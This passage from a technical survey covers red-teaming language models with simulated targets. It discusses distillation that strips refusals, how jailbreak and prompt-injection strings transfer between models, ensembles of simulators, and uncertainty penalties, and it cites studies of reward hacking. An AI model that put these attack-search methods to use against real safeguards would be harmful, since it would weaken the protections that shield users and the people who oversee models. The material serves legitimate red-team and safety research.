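A model can lose many of its refusals during distillation. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) copied Meditron-7B, a medical language model, by training a Llama 3 model on 25,000 of its harmless answers. This cost about $12, and they added no refusals to the training data. On a set of adversarial medical prompts, the copy gave unsafe replies to 86%, Meditron to 66%, and the Llama model before this training to 46%.

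Jahan and Sun were studying the danger of such copies, so they don't calculate a spurious rate. The limits above imply that between 23% and 40% of the prompts that succeeded on the copy would fail on Meditron. For the untrained Llama model, the range is 0% to 74%. Of the prompts that made Meditron misbehave, at least 30% failed on the Llama model, compared with at most 21% on the copy. Distillation seems to have given the copy more of Meditron's weaknesses, along with some that Meditron doesn't have. All three models were given the same prompts, so these figures don't involve a search on the copy. When Jahan and Sun ran a simple random search against the copy, it succeeded in every case they sampled.

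### Transfer within and between model families

Attacks often transfer between models with a common origin. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) tested defences against commands hidden in the material a model reads. They searched for a single string that would make a defended Llama 3 model obey a harmless hidden command, whatever else was in the prompt. The string worked on 75.3% of new prompts for that model, and on 63.9% for a separately released Llama 3.1 model with a later version of the same defence. Strings found using defended Mistral and Qwen models never worked on the Llama 3.1 model.

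Yang and colleagues also report a transfer rate of 0% for a string they found with a more ordinary search on the same Llama 3 model. But the string had already failed on that model, so the 0% rate is not evidence about how well attacks transfer.

An attack found on one model may fail on another, even when both come from the same company. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. The attacks often failed there, and they conclude that the attacker had learned to look for each opponent's particular weaknesses. This skill is useful against a live target, but on a simulator it would lead the attacker to the simulator's own quirks.

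### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

A substitute can behave exactly like its target and still not share all its weaknesses. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, distinguish attacks on a model's input, such as the text of a prompt, from attacks on its internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes from the input. They illustrate the difference with a simple network that turns an input x into a representation φ(x) and then takes a weighted sum of the numbers in it:

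f(x) = w · φ(x)

One network has the representation φ(x) and the weights w, and a second has Q⁻¹φ(x) and Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix, such as a rotation. The matrices cancel, so the two networks give the same output for every input, including any input an attacker has changed. But if the attacker adds δ directly to the representation, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). These changes are equal only if the two networks' representations are suitably aligned.

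For example, let w be (1, 0) and δ be (−3, 0). The attack lowers the first network's output by 3. If Q is a quarter turn, Qδ is (0, −3), and the second network's output doesn't change. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the average size of the effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) times the effect on the first. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1.2%, and half the time the attack pushes the output the wrong way.

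Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in trained models. They trained ten image classifiers with the same design but different random starting weights. Attacks that altered the images worked nearly as well on classifiers they weren't made for, but attacks on the internal layers mostly failed on the other classifiers. With language models, they optimised "soft prompts", lists of numbers that go into the model in place of words. Soft prompts that broke one model rarely had any effect on independently developed models, but they did transfer among 13 versions of a single Llama model. Those versions had received different further training, but their internal representations had stayed almost the same.

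Text attacks varied much more. Gupta and colleagues searched for text that worked on two models that accept both text and images, then tried it on 14 others. The same text could succeed every time on one model and never on another. It tended to do better on models built around the same language model. Gupta and colleagues think their distinction explains why earlier researchers failed to transfer attacks that used images. All these results measure how often attacks found on one model or set of models work on others.

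If a planner adjusted the simulator's internal numbers directly, nearly all the attacks it found might fail on the real target, however accurate the simulator's replies were. The red team also couldn't send such attacks through an ordinary chat window. A planner can avoid both problems by using the simulator's gradient only to choose words. But the proof that attacks on inputs transfer perfectly assumes that the two networks give the same output for every input, and a learned simulator is likely to differ from its target on unusual prompts.

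### Plans replayed from text simulators

The clearest data on how often successes in simulation fail in the real environment come from agents doing harmless tasks. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to simulate four text environments: household chores (ALFWorld), school science experiments (ScienceWorld), adventure games (TextWorld) and an online shop (WebShop). They trained each simulator on 40,000 recorded sessions of GPT-4o acting as the agent, or 70,000 for the shop. Seven language models then attempted tasks in the simulators, and the researchers replayed each agent's actions in the original environment without letting it adapt its plan.

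In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini completed every simulated game, but 69.4% of its plans worked on replay, so the spurious rate is exactly 30.6%. In most other cases, some plans failed in simulation, and Li and colleagues replayed those too, so their figures give only upper and lower limits on the spurious rate. The table shows selected results for the simulators built from Qwen2.5-7B, with spurious rates calculated from the success rates in simulation and on replay.

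| Environment and agent | Success in simulation | Success on replay | Spurious rate | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 69.4% | 30.6% | 0.71 |
| TextWorld, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 76.3% | 23.7% | 0.76 |
| TextWorld, GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5 | 84.6% | 86.7% | 0% to 16% | 0.95 |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0% | 36.6% | at least 27% | 0.99 |
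| WebShop, GPT-4o | 17.4% | 16.5% | at least 5% | 0.56 |
| WebShop, GPT-4o-mini | 4.9% | 1.0% | at least 80% | 0.16 |

The last row depends on very few plans. Its percentages fit five simulated successes in about 100 tasks, and at least four of those successes failed on replay. With a second simulator, built from Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o-mini again had a few simulated successes in the shop, and none of its plans worked on replay.

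The consistency ratio is Li and colleagues' own measure, and it answers a different question. It divides the success rate on replay by the success rate of the same agent when it works in the real environment from the start:

consistency ratio = success on replay / success in the real environment

The ratio of success on replay to success in the real environment doesn't include the success rate in simulation. GPT-4 Turbo completed 36.8% of the ScienceWorld tasks when it worked in the real environment, and 36.6% of its simulated plans worked on replay, a ratio of 0.99. But it had succeeded in 50% of the simulated tasks, so at least 27% of those successes were spurious. A red team that treated the ratio as the share of simulated attacks that work on replay would expect almost no spurious attacks.

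A low ratio can also be misleading. GPT-4o completed 29.4% of the real shopping tasks and 17.4% of the simulated ones, and 16.5% of its plans worked on replay. Its ratio of 0.56 is low largely because the agent succeeded less often in the simulated shop, so it had fewer successful plans to replay. The spurious rate could be as low as 5%, but the published figures don't rule out a much higher one.

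The shop is hard to simulate because a search can return a huge variety of products. When Li and colleagues started the simulation with real search results, GPT-4o's consistency rose from 56% to nearly 100%, meaning that its simulated plans worked in the real shop about as often as its ordinary attempts there. A red team might get a similar benefit by giving its simulator the real documents that the target will read, or the target's real reply to an opening message. The size of the effect on the spurious rate is unclear, because the consistency ratio leaves out how often the agent succeeded in the improved simulation.

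Simulators also reject plans that would have worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 45.6% of the simulated ScienceWorld tasks, but 58.0% of its plans worked when replayed in the real environment, so at least 12% of its plans failed only in simulation.

### Why the rates vary so widely

Part of the variation comes from how often plans work in the real environment. GPT-4o-mini completes 97% of the real TextWorld games but only 6% of the real shopping tasks. A simulator that approved 90% of the plans that work and 10% of those that don't would have a spurious rate of 0.3% on the games and 64% on the shopping tasks. Attacks on a well-defended model rarely work, so red teaming is more like the shopping tasks in this respect.

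The rate also depends on how closely the agent's behaviour matches the simulator's training data. Li and colleagues attribute GPT-4o-mini's poor results to a mismatch, because the simulators were trained on GPT-4o's sessions and a weaker agent takes odd actions that GPT-4o seldom took. A red-team planner's behaviour would probably differ more from ordinary conversations than GPT-4o-mini's does from GPT-4o's.

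Broader training data may not solve the problem. Li and colleagues trained one ScienceWorld simulator on 4,000 sessions by GPT-4o and another on 1,000 sessions from each of four agents. They tested both with four agents that had supplied no training data. The mixed data raised GPT-4o-mini's consistency ratio from 0.49 to 0.81. But while all four agents succeeded more often on replay than in the simulator trained only on GPT-4o, they succeeded less often on replay than in the mixed simulator. At least 17% to 30% of their successes in the mixed simulator were spurious, depending on the agent. Mixing the data seems to have made the simulator too easy instead of too hard, and the consistency ratio doesn't show this change.

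Changing the simulator can also lower one agent's spurious rate and raise another's. In TextWorld, 23.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's simulated successes were spurious with the simulator built from Qwen, but only 6% to 7% were with the one built from Llama. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 30.6% with the Qwen simulator to between 37% and 46% with the Llama one. A red team therefore can't assume that a spurious rate measured with one agent will hold for another, even with the same simulator and target.

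Some simulators are out of date. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) wrote a program that imitates an AI security analyst reading computer logs in which an intruder has hidden instructions. They set the attacks' success rates by hand from earlier research, and compared the program with GPT-4o-mini in 48 combinations of attack, defence and task. The program isn't a learned simulator, and no planner used it to search for attacks. It predicted that one old, well-known kind of attack would succeed 92% of the time, but the attack never worked on GPT-4o-mini, so every simulated success was spurious. For another kind, it predicted 95% and the real rate was 96%, so at most about 5% of the simulated successes could be spurious. The correlation between predicted and real success across all conditions was only 0.22 to 0.47, depending on the task. Pandey and Bhujang conclude that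 such simulations can suggest hypotheses but can't show how robust a model is.

The rates in *From Word to World* also leave out the effect of search. The agents were ordinary language models trying to finish their tasks, and they weren't optimised against the simulators. GPT-4o-mini's 30.6% is therefore closer to the spurious rate for prompts chosen without search than to the rate for a planner's best finds. A planner that tried thousands of variations on the same simulator would probably have a higher spurious rate.

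In another experiment, which is a little closer to a search, Li and colleagues let shopping agents check a purchase with the simulator before making it, since a purchase ends the task. The agent bought the item only if the simulator predicted success, and otherwise kept shopping, up to a maximum number of checks. With at most two checks, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate in the real shop rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, but with up to 50 it was only 25.6%. Three other agents also did best with a limit of two or four checks and lost some of the gain at 50, while GPT-4o kept improving, from 29.4% to 36.7%. Li and colleagues think that repeated checks changed how the agents behaved, which made the simulator less accurate. Selection could have the same effect, since each extra check is another chance for the simulator to wrongly predict success. The three other agents' losses were less than four percentage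 points, so they may be due to chance.

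## Ensembles of simulators

If an attack has to work on an ensemble of simulators, the planner can exploit an error only when enough of the simulators share it. The value of an ensemble therefore depends on how much its members' errors differ, and simulators of the same language model may share many errors.

### How ensembles work in robotics

Ensembles became popular in model-based reinforcement learning through methods for controlling simulated robots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such method, PETS, which trained five neural networks to predict a robot's next state. Each network had its own training set, drawn at random with replacement from the original data, which left out about 37% of the records on average and repeated others. The networks therefore tend to agree where data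 are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce.

To score a series of actions, PETS simulates it 20 times, with one of the five networks predicting each step, and averages the rewards. The robot carries out only the first action, then plans again from its real position.

Because the networks predict probabilities, PETS can separate uncertainty caused by the target's own randomness from uncertainty caused by a lack of data. Suppose a target flatters the poet in half of its replies. Five good simulators would all predict 50%. If some predict 5% and others 95%, the simulators lack data. Their average may still be 50%, so only their disagreement distinguishes this case from the first.

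On a simulated running robot, PETS needed 8 times less data than one leading method with no learned model, and 125 times less than another. The ensemble accounts for only part of this success. A single network that predicted probabilities came close to the full method, as did an ensemble of networks that each predicted one outcome.

*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera et al., 2018) used an ensemble to train a policy. With a single model, the policy's predicted performance rose while its real performance fell. The ensemble members learned from the same data and differed only in their random starting weights and the order in which they saw the data. At each simulated step, a randomly chosen member predicted what would happen next, so the policy couldn't rely on one member's mistakes for long. Training continued only while the policy was improving on more than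 70% of the members. In a comparison of 1, 5, 10 and 20 models, more models gave better results, especially for robots with complicated movements.

The way they combined the predictions also mattered. The policy still learned to exploit the models in one task when every step followed the members' mean or median prediction. It could also exploit them when the same member was used for a whole simulated run. A red team that copied the random method would have a randomly chosen simulator write each reply in a conversation. The simulated target might then change its tone or contradict itself, which could create new errors, so the red team should compare this method with using one simulator for the whole conversation.

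A more cautious planner uses the worst case, which means scoring each attack by the lowest score that any member gives it.

PETS is still in use. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it the most popular method of its kind and extends it into a new method for reducing emissions. *Entropy-regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2025) uses the five-member PETS ensemble as the baseline for testing newer ways of training the members.

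### Why independent errors matter

Suppose a red team has five simulators, and each gives the wrong answer for 10% of the candidates that work on the target and 10% of those that fail. As in the earlier example, the planner proposes 100,000 candidates, of which 100 work on the target. The table shows what happens if the team accepts a candidate when at least three simulators predict that it will work (a majority), or only when all five do (unanimity).

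| Simulators and rule | Real attacks accepted | Failing attacks accepted | Spurious rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 90 | 9,990 | 99.1% |
| Five with independent errors, majority | 99 | 855 | 89.6% |
| Five with independent errors, unanimity | 59 | 1 | 1.7% |
| Five with identical errors, either rule | 90 | 9,990 | 99.1% |

If the simulators' errors are independent, all five will wrongly predict that a failing attack works with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Requiring all five to predict success therefore removes almost every failing attack, but it also rejects 41 of the 100 real ones. If the errors are identical, using five simulators gives the same results as using one.

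Even a small overlap in the simulators' errors removes most of the benefit. Suppose a shared flaw makes all five simulators wrongly predict success for 1% of the failing attacks, while their other errors remain independent and each simulator's total error rate is still 10%. The unanimity rule still accepts 59 real attacks, but it now accepts about 1,000 failing ones, so 94% of the accepted attacks are spurious. With ten simulators that share the flaw, the rule would still accept those 1,000 failing attacks but only 35 real ones.

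A planner that revises its attempts will probably have an even higher spurious rate, because its revisions will tend to exploit the simulators' shared flaw, where unanimous approval is easiest to get.

For simulators that return scores, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe how the benefit shrinks as errors become more alike. If each of J members has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ, then

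variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

An ensemble of J simulators whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ is equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent simulators. At a correlation of 0.5, five simulators are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones and twenty to about 1.9, and adding more never raises this above 2.

Afrin and Shihab also give an upper bound on how much a search can inflate the winning score. If extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the highest-scoring of K candidates is overrated by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the variance of the simulators' average error. The bound excludes any error that raises all the candidates' scores equally. With 1,000 candidates and a standard deviation of 1 for each simulator's error, the bound is 3.7 for one simulator, 1.7 for five with independent errors, and 2.9 for five whose errors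 have a correlation of 0.5.

Disagreement between the members warns of errors that only some of them make. But the more their errors have in common, the less they disagree, even though averaging then removes less of the error. Afrin and Shihab prove that the members' scores alone can never reveal a shared error. Suppose five simulators all score the message about the grandmother's birthday at 0.8. They are all right if the target would also score 0.8, but all wrong by 0.7 if it would score 0.1. Because their scores are the same in both cases, only a replay can show which case is true.

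Random mistakes by the judge complicate the replay because they look like errors shared by every simulator. If the judge scores a reply 0.3 too low, all five simulators seem to have overrated the attack by an extra 0.3. Afrin and Shihab show that a second judge can correct for this, provided its mistakes are independent of the first judge's. They suggest combining different kinds of judge, such as an exact automatic check and a language model.

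### Ensembles of reward models

Reward models provide the best evidence on whether the language models in an ensemble make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiments of Gao and colleagues with ensembles of five reward models. All five started from the same pretrained model (one already trained on a large body of general text) and were then trained on the same data. They differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. A much larger reward model supplied the true reward. To imitate disagreement between human raters, Coste and colleagues also ran a version in which 25% of the training labels were wrong.

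In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final true reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single reward model. With noisy labels, optimising the members' average score eventually lowered the true reward, but optimising the worst-case score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement did not.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Using the ensemble's worst-case score reduced the damage, but preventing it entirely also required a small penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance. Ensembles of four models usually did about as well as ensembles of five.

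The ensemble members' shared origin mattered. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models at each of three sizes. The five models of each size differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and which part of the text collection they were trained on. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary test data, the 25 were almost equally accurate.

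The reward models differed more on the answers that optimisation selected. When one reward model picked the best of several answers, others built on the same pretrained model tended to overrate its choice too, while those with different pretraining scored it significantly lower. For the largest reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the original language model, as judged by a still larger reward model. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, less than half the improvement from an ensemble with separate pretraining, which reached 90%.

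Members pretrained separately still shared many errors. In reinforcement learning for a helpful assistant, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50% for three of the five members and for the ensemble, compared with about 8% in the training data. Summaries written for quality doubled in length. Summaries written for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Every member rewarded these habits, so they could not be detected from disagreement between members. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction when they are far from the training data.

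Later results are also mixed. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that using three reward models instead of one reduced the damage, and that a single model with three separate output layers, which needs less compute, did about as well as the full ensemble. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved that the result of optimising an ensemble approaches that of optimising the true reward as the ensemble grows, but only if the members' errors are independent and average out to zero, so adding members does not remove errors they share.

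Combining models from different companies does not solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model on maths problems with four language models as evaluators, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was their average confidence that an answer was correct. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. This was a hard test for an ensemble, because one of the evaluators was the model under training, and because averaging lets a high score from one member offset a low score from another. Using the lowest score from four fixed evaluators might have delayed the fall in accuracy.

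### When eight models agree and the ninth does not

In the reward-model experiments, the ensemble scores answers. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) ran a test much closer to red teaming, in which the ensemble consists of models under attack. They studied more than 40 models that read both images and text, and used the models' gradients to find images that would make them comply with harmful requests.

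Three of their searches each optimised one image against eight models at once. Each image worked on all eight models in its group, even for requests not used in the search, but on none of the models outside the group. If a red team had used the eight models as simulators of one of the outside models, the attack could have succeeded on all eight simulators and still failed on the target.

Finding an image that worked on all eight models also took about as many optimisation steps as finding one that worked on a single model. This is probably easier with images than with text, because the optimiser can adjust thousands of pixels by tiny amounts. Attacks written in words transfer between models more often, so a text planner's results might be less extreme. Still, the experiment shows that a strong optimiser can make several models agree without finding a weakness that other models share.

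Schaeffer and colleagues found one way to make the attacks transfer. They took nine models that shared a starting point and differed in one detail of later training, such as extra data or more passes through the same data. An image optimised against one of these models worked partly or not at all on the others. An image optimised against an ensemble of eight worked almost as well as possible on the ninth, and larger ensembles did better than smaller ones. The exception was a model that had gone through an additional training stage, on which even the image optimised against the other eight failed.

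Adding members therefore helped if they were closely related to the target and otherwise had no effect. A developer testing its own model could build such an ensemble from versions of the model saved at different points in training. An outside red team would have to approximate one by distilling the target into several substitutes.

### Driving simulators built separately

Ensembles have done better in tests of self-driving software, where different teams built the simulators by hand. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* presents a method called MultiSim, which searches for roads where lane-keeping software lets the car leave its lane. It tests the software on each road in two simulators and favours roads where the software fails similarly in both. A third simulator, not used in the search, then runs a sample of the failures five times each, and a failure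 counts as valid only if it happens every time.

On average across three driving systems, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid. The figure was 65% for an earlier method that searched in two simulators separately and then compared the results, and 47% for searches in a single simulator.

The gap between 47% and 70% overstates the benefit of searching with an ensemble, because failures from a single-simulator search had to recur in both of the other simulators, while MultiSim's had to recur in only one. If each of these checks independently confirmed 69% of failures, about 47% would pass two checks, so the stricter test could explain nearly the whole gap. The checks are probably not independent, so it may explain only part. The comparison with the earlier two-simulator method is fairer because failures from both methods had to recur in only one other simulator. MultiSim's gain in that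 comparison was five percentage points.

The results also varied widely between pairs of simulators. With BeamNG and Donkey, about 98% of the failures were valid for two of the driving systems, but only about 26% for the third. Pairing BeamNG with Udacity instead raised the third system's share to 80%, probably because the systems have different weaknesses. BeamNG and Donkey differ in how they model a car's movement, which helps to expose steering faults, while BeamNG and Udacity differ more in the camera images they generate.

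The 98% may be partly due to the simulator used for checking. For the BeamNG and Donkey pair this was Udacity, where the simulated car steers less sharply than in the other two. A car that can't turn well leaves its lane more easily, so some failures may occur in Udacity that would not occur in a more realistic simulator. In red teaming, spurious attacks would likewise pass the check if the held-out simulator were too easy to attack.

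To save work, the researchers also trained a classifier to recognise roads on which two simulators would probably disagree, and skipped those roads. For the driving system with the 26% rate, this raised the share of valid failures to 44% and their average number from about four to eight per run. It made little difference to the number of valid failures for the other two systems. A red team with several large substitute models could similarly use a small classifier to skip candidates, though it would lose any real attacks on which the substitutes disagree.

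None of these failures was tested on a road. The study treats a failure in all three simulators as a true defect in the driving software, but the three might share a mistake, such as how they draw the end of a road.

### Which simulators to include and which to hold back

A good ensemble for red teaming needs members that resemble the target but make different mistakes. Five copies of one substitute, fine-tuned with different random seeds, would be easy to make but would share any errors from their common pretraining. A better ensemble would combine substitutes from several model families, each distilled from the target, with a different kind of simulator, such as a model that predicts only whether an attack will succeed. Training the members on different samples of the target's replies may also help, as in PETS.

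Some errors would remain even with an ensemble, because gaps in the red team's records and filters the team doesn't know about can make every simulator wrong at once. The simulators may also share errors because many language models have learned from much of the same public text.

The team can measure the overlap by replaying a random sample of candidates and noting which simulators were wrong on each one. If two simulators are each wrong on 10% of the sample and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1% of it. If both are wrong on 8%, the second simulator adds little, and the team should replace it with one that differs more from the first, even if it is slightly less accurate. The team should include candidates from the planner in the sample, because Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models looked almost equally good on ordinary data and differed mainly after optimisation.

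The choice of rule depends on how many attacks the team can replay on the target. Unanimity suits a team with few queries to the target, since it removes the most spurious attacks. A team that can replay more should accept attacks that work on a majority of simulators, or even test some that work on only one, so that it misses fewer real attacks.

At least one simulator should stay out of the search. Once a planner has optimised an attack against five simulators, the attack's success on them is weak evidence that it will work on the target, as Schaeffer and colleagues' images show. Testing the attack on a sixth simulator that had no influence on the search can still provide new evidence. In the earlier example with a shared flaw, 59 real attacks and about 1,000 spurious ones succeeded on the five simulators. If the sixth is also wrong 10% of the time but doesn't have the flaw, 53 of the real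 attacks and 100 of the spurious ones succeed on it, so the spurious rate falls from 94% to 65%. If it has the flaw, nearly all the spurious attacks succeed on it and the rate stays at about 95%.

The held-out simulator should therefore have as little in common with the others as possible. When Eisenstein and colleagues judged their results with a model that was not trained on the same preference data, they found more exploitation than their usual evaluator had shown. The team should also use the held-out simulator sparingly. If the team repeatedly changes the planner and keeps whichever version scores best on the held-out simulator, it is searching against that simulator too and will need a new one.

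## Penalties for uncertain predictions

An uncertainty penalty subtracts a multiple of the simulator's estimated error from each attack's simulated score. The error is estimated from how far apart the ensemble members' scores are, which is not used when the ensemble votes on an attack.

### Two forms of penalty

Two methods from 2020 made such penalties standard in offline reinforcement learning. One of them, MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, lowers the reward at every simulated step. Bista writes the penalised reward as

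r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u(s, a) estimates the simulator's error for action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

MOPO guarantees that a policy's true return is at least as high as its penalised return in the simulator, but only if u is never smaller than the simulator's real error and λ is high enough to cover the largest loss of reward that a wrong prediction could cause. The error here is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the real environment assign to the same set of outcomes. The proof replaces the simulator with the real environment one step at a time and adds up the largest change that each replacement could cause.

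The guarantee is simpler for a red team that gives a conversation 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, with no discounting. A wrong reply can then cost at most 1, so λ = 1 is enough, and

real success probability ≥ simulated success probability − expected sum of u over all messages

If an attack takes five messages, succeeds in 80% of simulations, and has an estimated error of 0.1 at each message, it should work on the target at least 30% of the time.

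The true figure could be much higher. The NeurIPS reviewers' summary of *MOPO* (2020) mentions that the bound is loose. It would be especially loose for language models, because a simulator and a target that word the same refusal differently can have a total variation distance close to 1 even though the judge scores both replies zero.

The other method, *MOReL* (2020), divides the simulated world into familiar and unfamiliar parts. Its transition rule is

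- if (s, a) is familiar, the simulator predicts the next state as usual
- if (s, a) is unfamiliar, the run moves to a state called HALT and stays there, with a reward of −κ

In theory, the method counts a state and action as familiar if the simulator's error there is below a set limit. In practice, it uses the largest disagreement between any two members of an ensemble in place of that error. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a newer version that ends the run with a reward of zero. A reward of zero would be enough for most red teams, since a judge's score usually can't go below zero.

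MOReL's guarantee also shows how much caution can worsen the result. The possible loss relative to the best policy includes a term proportional to the expected value of γ^T, where T is the number of steps the best policy takes before it reaches an unfamiliar situation. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, this term is at 90% of its maximum if the best attack's first unfamiliar message is its second, and at 35% if it is its eleventh.

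### Three attacks, with and without a penalty

Suppose the red team is again trying to coax the target into flattery, and has three candidate messages. The numbers are invented, and λ is 1.

| Message | Simulated score | Estimated error | Penalised score | Score on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the poem won a school prize | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Mixes three languages | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
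| Presents the poem as computer code | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

The penalty makes the planner choose the school prize, which scores 0.65 on the target, instead of the message in three languages, which scores only 0.45. It changes the choice whenever λ is above 0.5. MOReL would also choose the school prize if it treated conversations with an estimated error above 0.3 as unfamiliar, because it would end the other two.

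The guarantee holds here, since every message scores at least as high on the target as its penalised score. But the best attack, the poem presented as code, has the lowest penalised score, so ranking attacks by a lower bound on their real scores can put them in the wrong order.

The guarantee fails if the estimated error is too small. If the estimated error for the message in three languages were 0.10 instead of 0.50, its penalised score would be 0.80. The planner would choose it, and its real score would be 0.35 lower than that supposed minimum.

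### What penalties achieved in offline reinforcement learning

MOPO did better than earlier methods on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded robot-control tasks on which random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100. On 12 of these tasks, MOPO's published scores averaged 36.7 and MOReL's 64.4. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) list both figures in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, but point out that MOReL's scores came from a later version of the collection with better recordings.

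Lu and colleagues found that scores depended heavily on the details of the method. They replaced MOPO's error estimate with a standard measure of ensemble uncertainty, used longer simulated runs, and adjusted λ automatically. With one group of settings for all 12 tasks, the average score was 49.0, which was 43% higher than in their own runs of MOPO. When they tuned the settings for each task, it rose to 65.2. The best values of λ ranged from 0.21 to 39, whereas the MOPO paper had tried only 1 and 5.

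*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) later applied penalties to real robots. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of the same approach on a simulated four-legged robot. A larger λ brought the learned model's predicted reward closer to the reward in a conventional physics simulator, but also lowered the predicted reward.

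Some of the early gains from these penalties may have had little to do with errors in the learned model. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the true environment, which eliminated the errors and reduced every penalty to zero. The methods then failed on most tasks, even though removing the errors should have improved their performance.

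Sims and colleagues trace the failure to the agents' estimates of future reward. The agents trained in short simulated runs and had to estimate how much reward would follow the last step. Some states could be reached only at that step, so training never corrected the estimates for them, and the agents learned to seek out states whose value they greatly overestimated. Rewards in the simulated runs stayed below 10, but the agents' estimates implied rewards of around 100 million. The penalties had been suppressing this problem by accident. A red-team planner that only scores finished conversations doesn't make such estimates, so a penalty should help it less.

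In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained agents without a penalty and then added one. They scaled λ to equal the amount the penalty subtracts at a step of average uncertainty.

| λ | Average score on 12 D4RL tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 |
| 1 | 73.1 |
| 5 | 57.4 |

On average, a small penalty made almost no difference and a large one hurt performance. But penalties helped a lot on some tasks, including one with a hopping robot, where a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best method with built-in caution averaged 83.6, slightly more than the agents without a penalty. Even those agents had some protection against uncertain predictions, because Ni and colleagues ended a simulated run when its uncertainty exceeded the highest value in the training data.

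### Randomness and ignorance

Bista explains that a penalty should measure only the simulator's ignorance about the target, not the randomness in the target's replies. As in PETS, disagreement between ensemble members separates the two. Let pⱼ be the probability of success that member j predicts, and p̄ the average over J members. Then

p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/J) Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) + (1/J) Σ (pⱼ − p̄)²

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first sum on the right measures randomness in the replies, and the last sum measures disagreement between the simulators. If five simulators all predict 50%, the total is 0.25 and all of it comes from randomness. If they predict 5%, 5%, 50%, 95% and 95%, the total is still 0.25, but randomness accounts for 0.088 and disagreement for 0.162. The planner should subtract a penalty based only on the disagreement.

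Methods from robotics often don't separate randomness from disagreement between ensemble members. MOPO originally estimated uncertainty as the largest amount of randomness that any ensemble member predicted, and Lu and colleagues' preferred measure adds the two together. This did little harm because their test environments were deterministic, so the same action in the same state always had the same result. A red team that copied either measure would penalise attacks just because they work only some of the time.

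Sampling noise can look like disagreement between simulators. Even if five simulators have the same underlying probability of 50%, estimating each one from only ten replies will produce estimates with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. The team should either sample more replies or subtract the disagreement expected from chance.

### Estimating a language-model simulator's error

Token entropy needs no extra training. At each position, the simulator gives a probability p to every possible next token, and the entropy is −Σ p log p. It is zero when one token has all the probability and high when many tokens are about equally likely. But entropy mostly measures uncertainty about wording. If the simulator splits its probability between "lovely" and "wonderful", entropy is high even when all the likely replies praise the user's poem.

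*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a finding that how well an agent plans with a learned model is only weakly related to the model's total prediction error, but strongly related to its error on the variables that matter to the decision. In red teaming, the variable that matters is the judge's score, so the team could train the simulator to predict the judge's verdict before writing the reply. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a similar design for predicting the outcome of running a machine-learning program. The model first predicts the type of error the program will produce, if any, and its uncertainty is 1 minus the probability of the most likely type.

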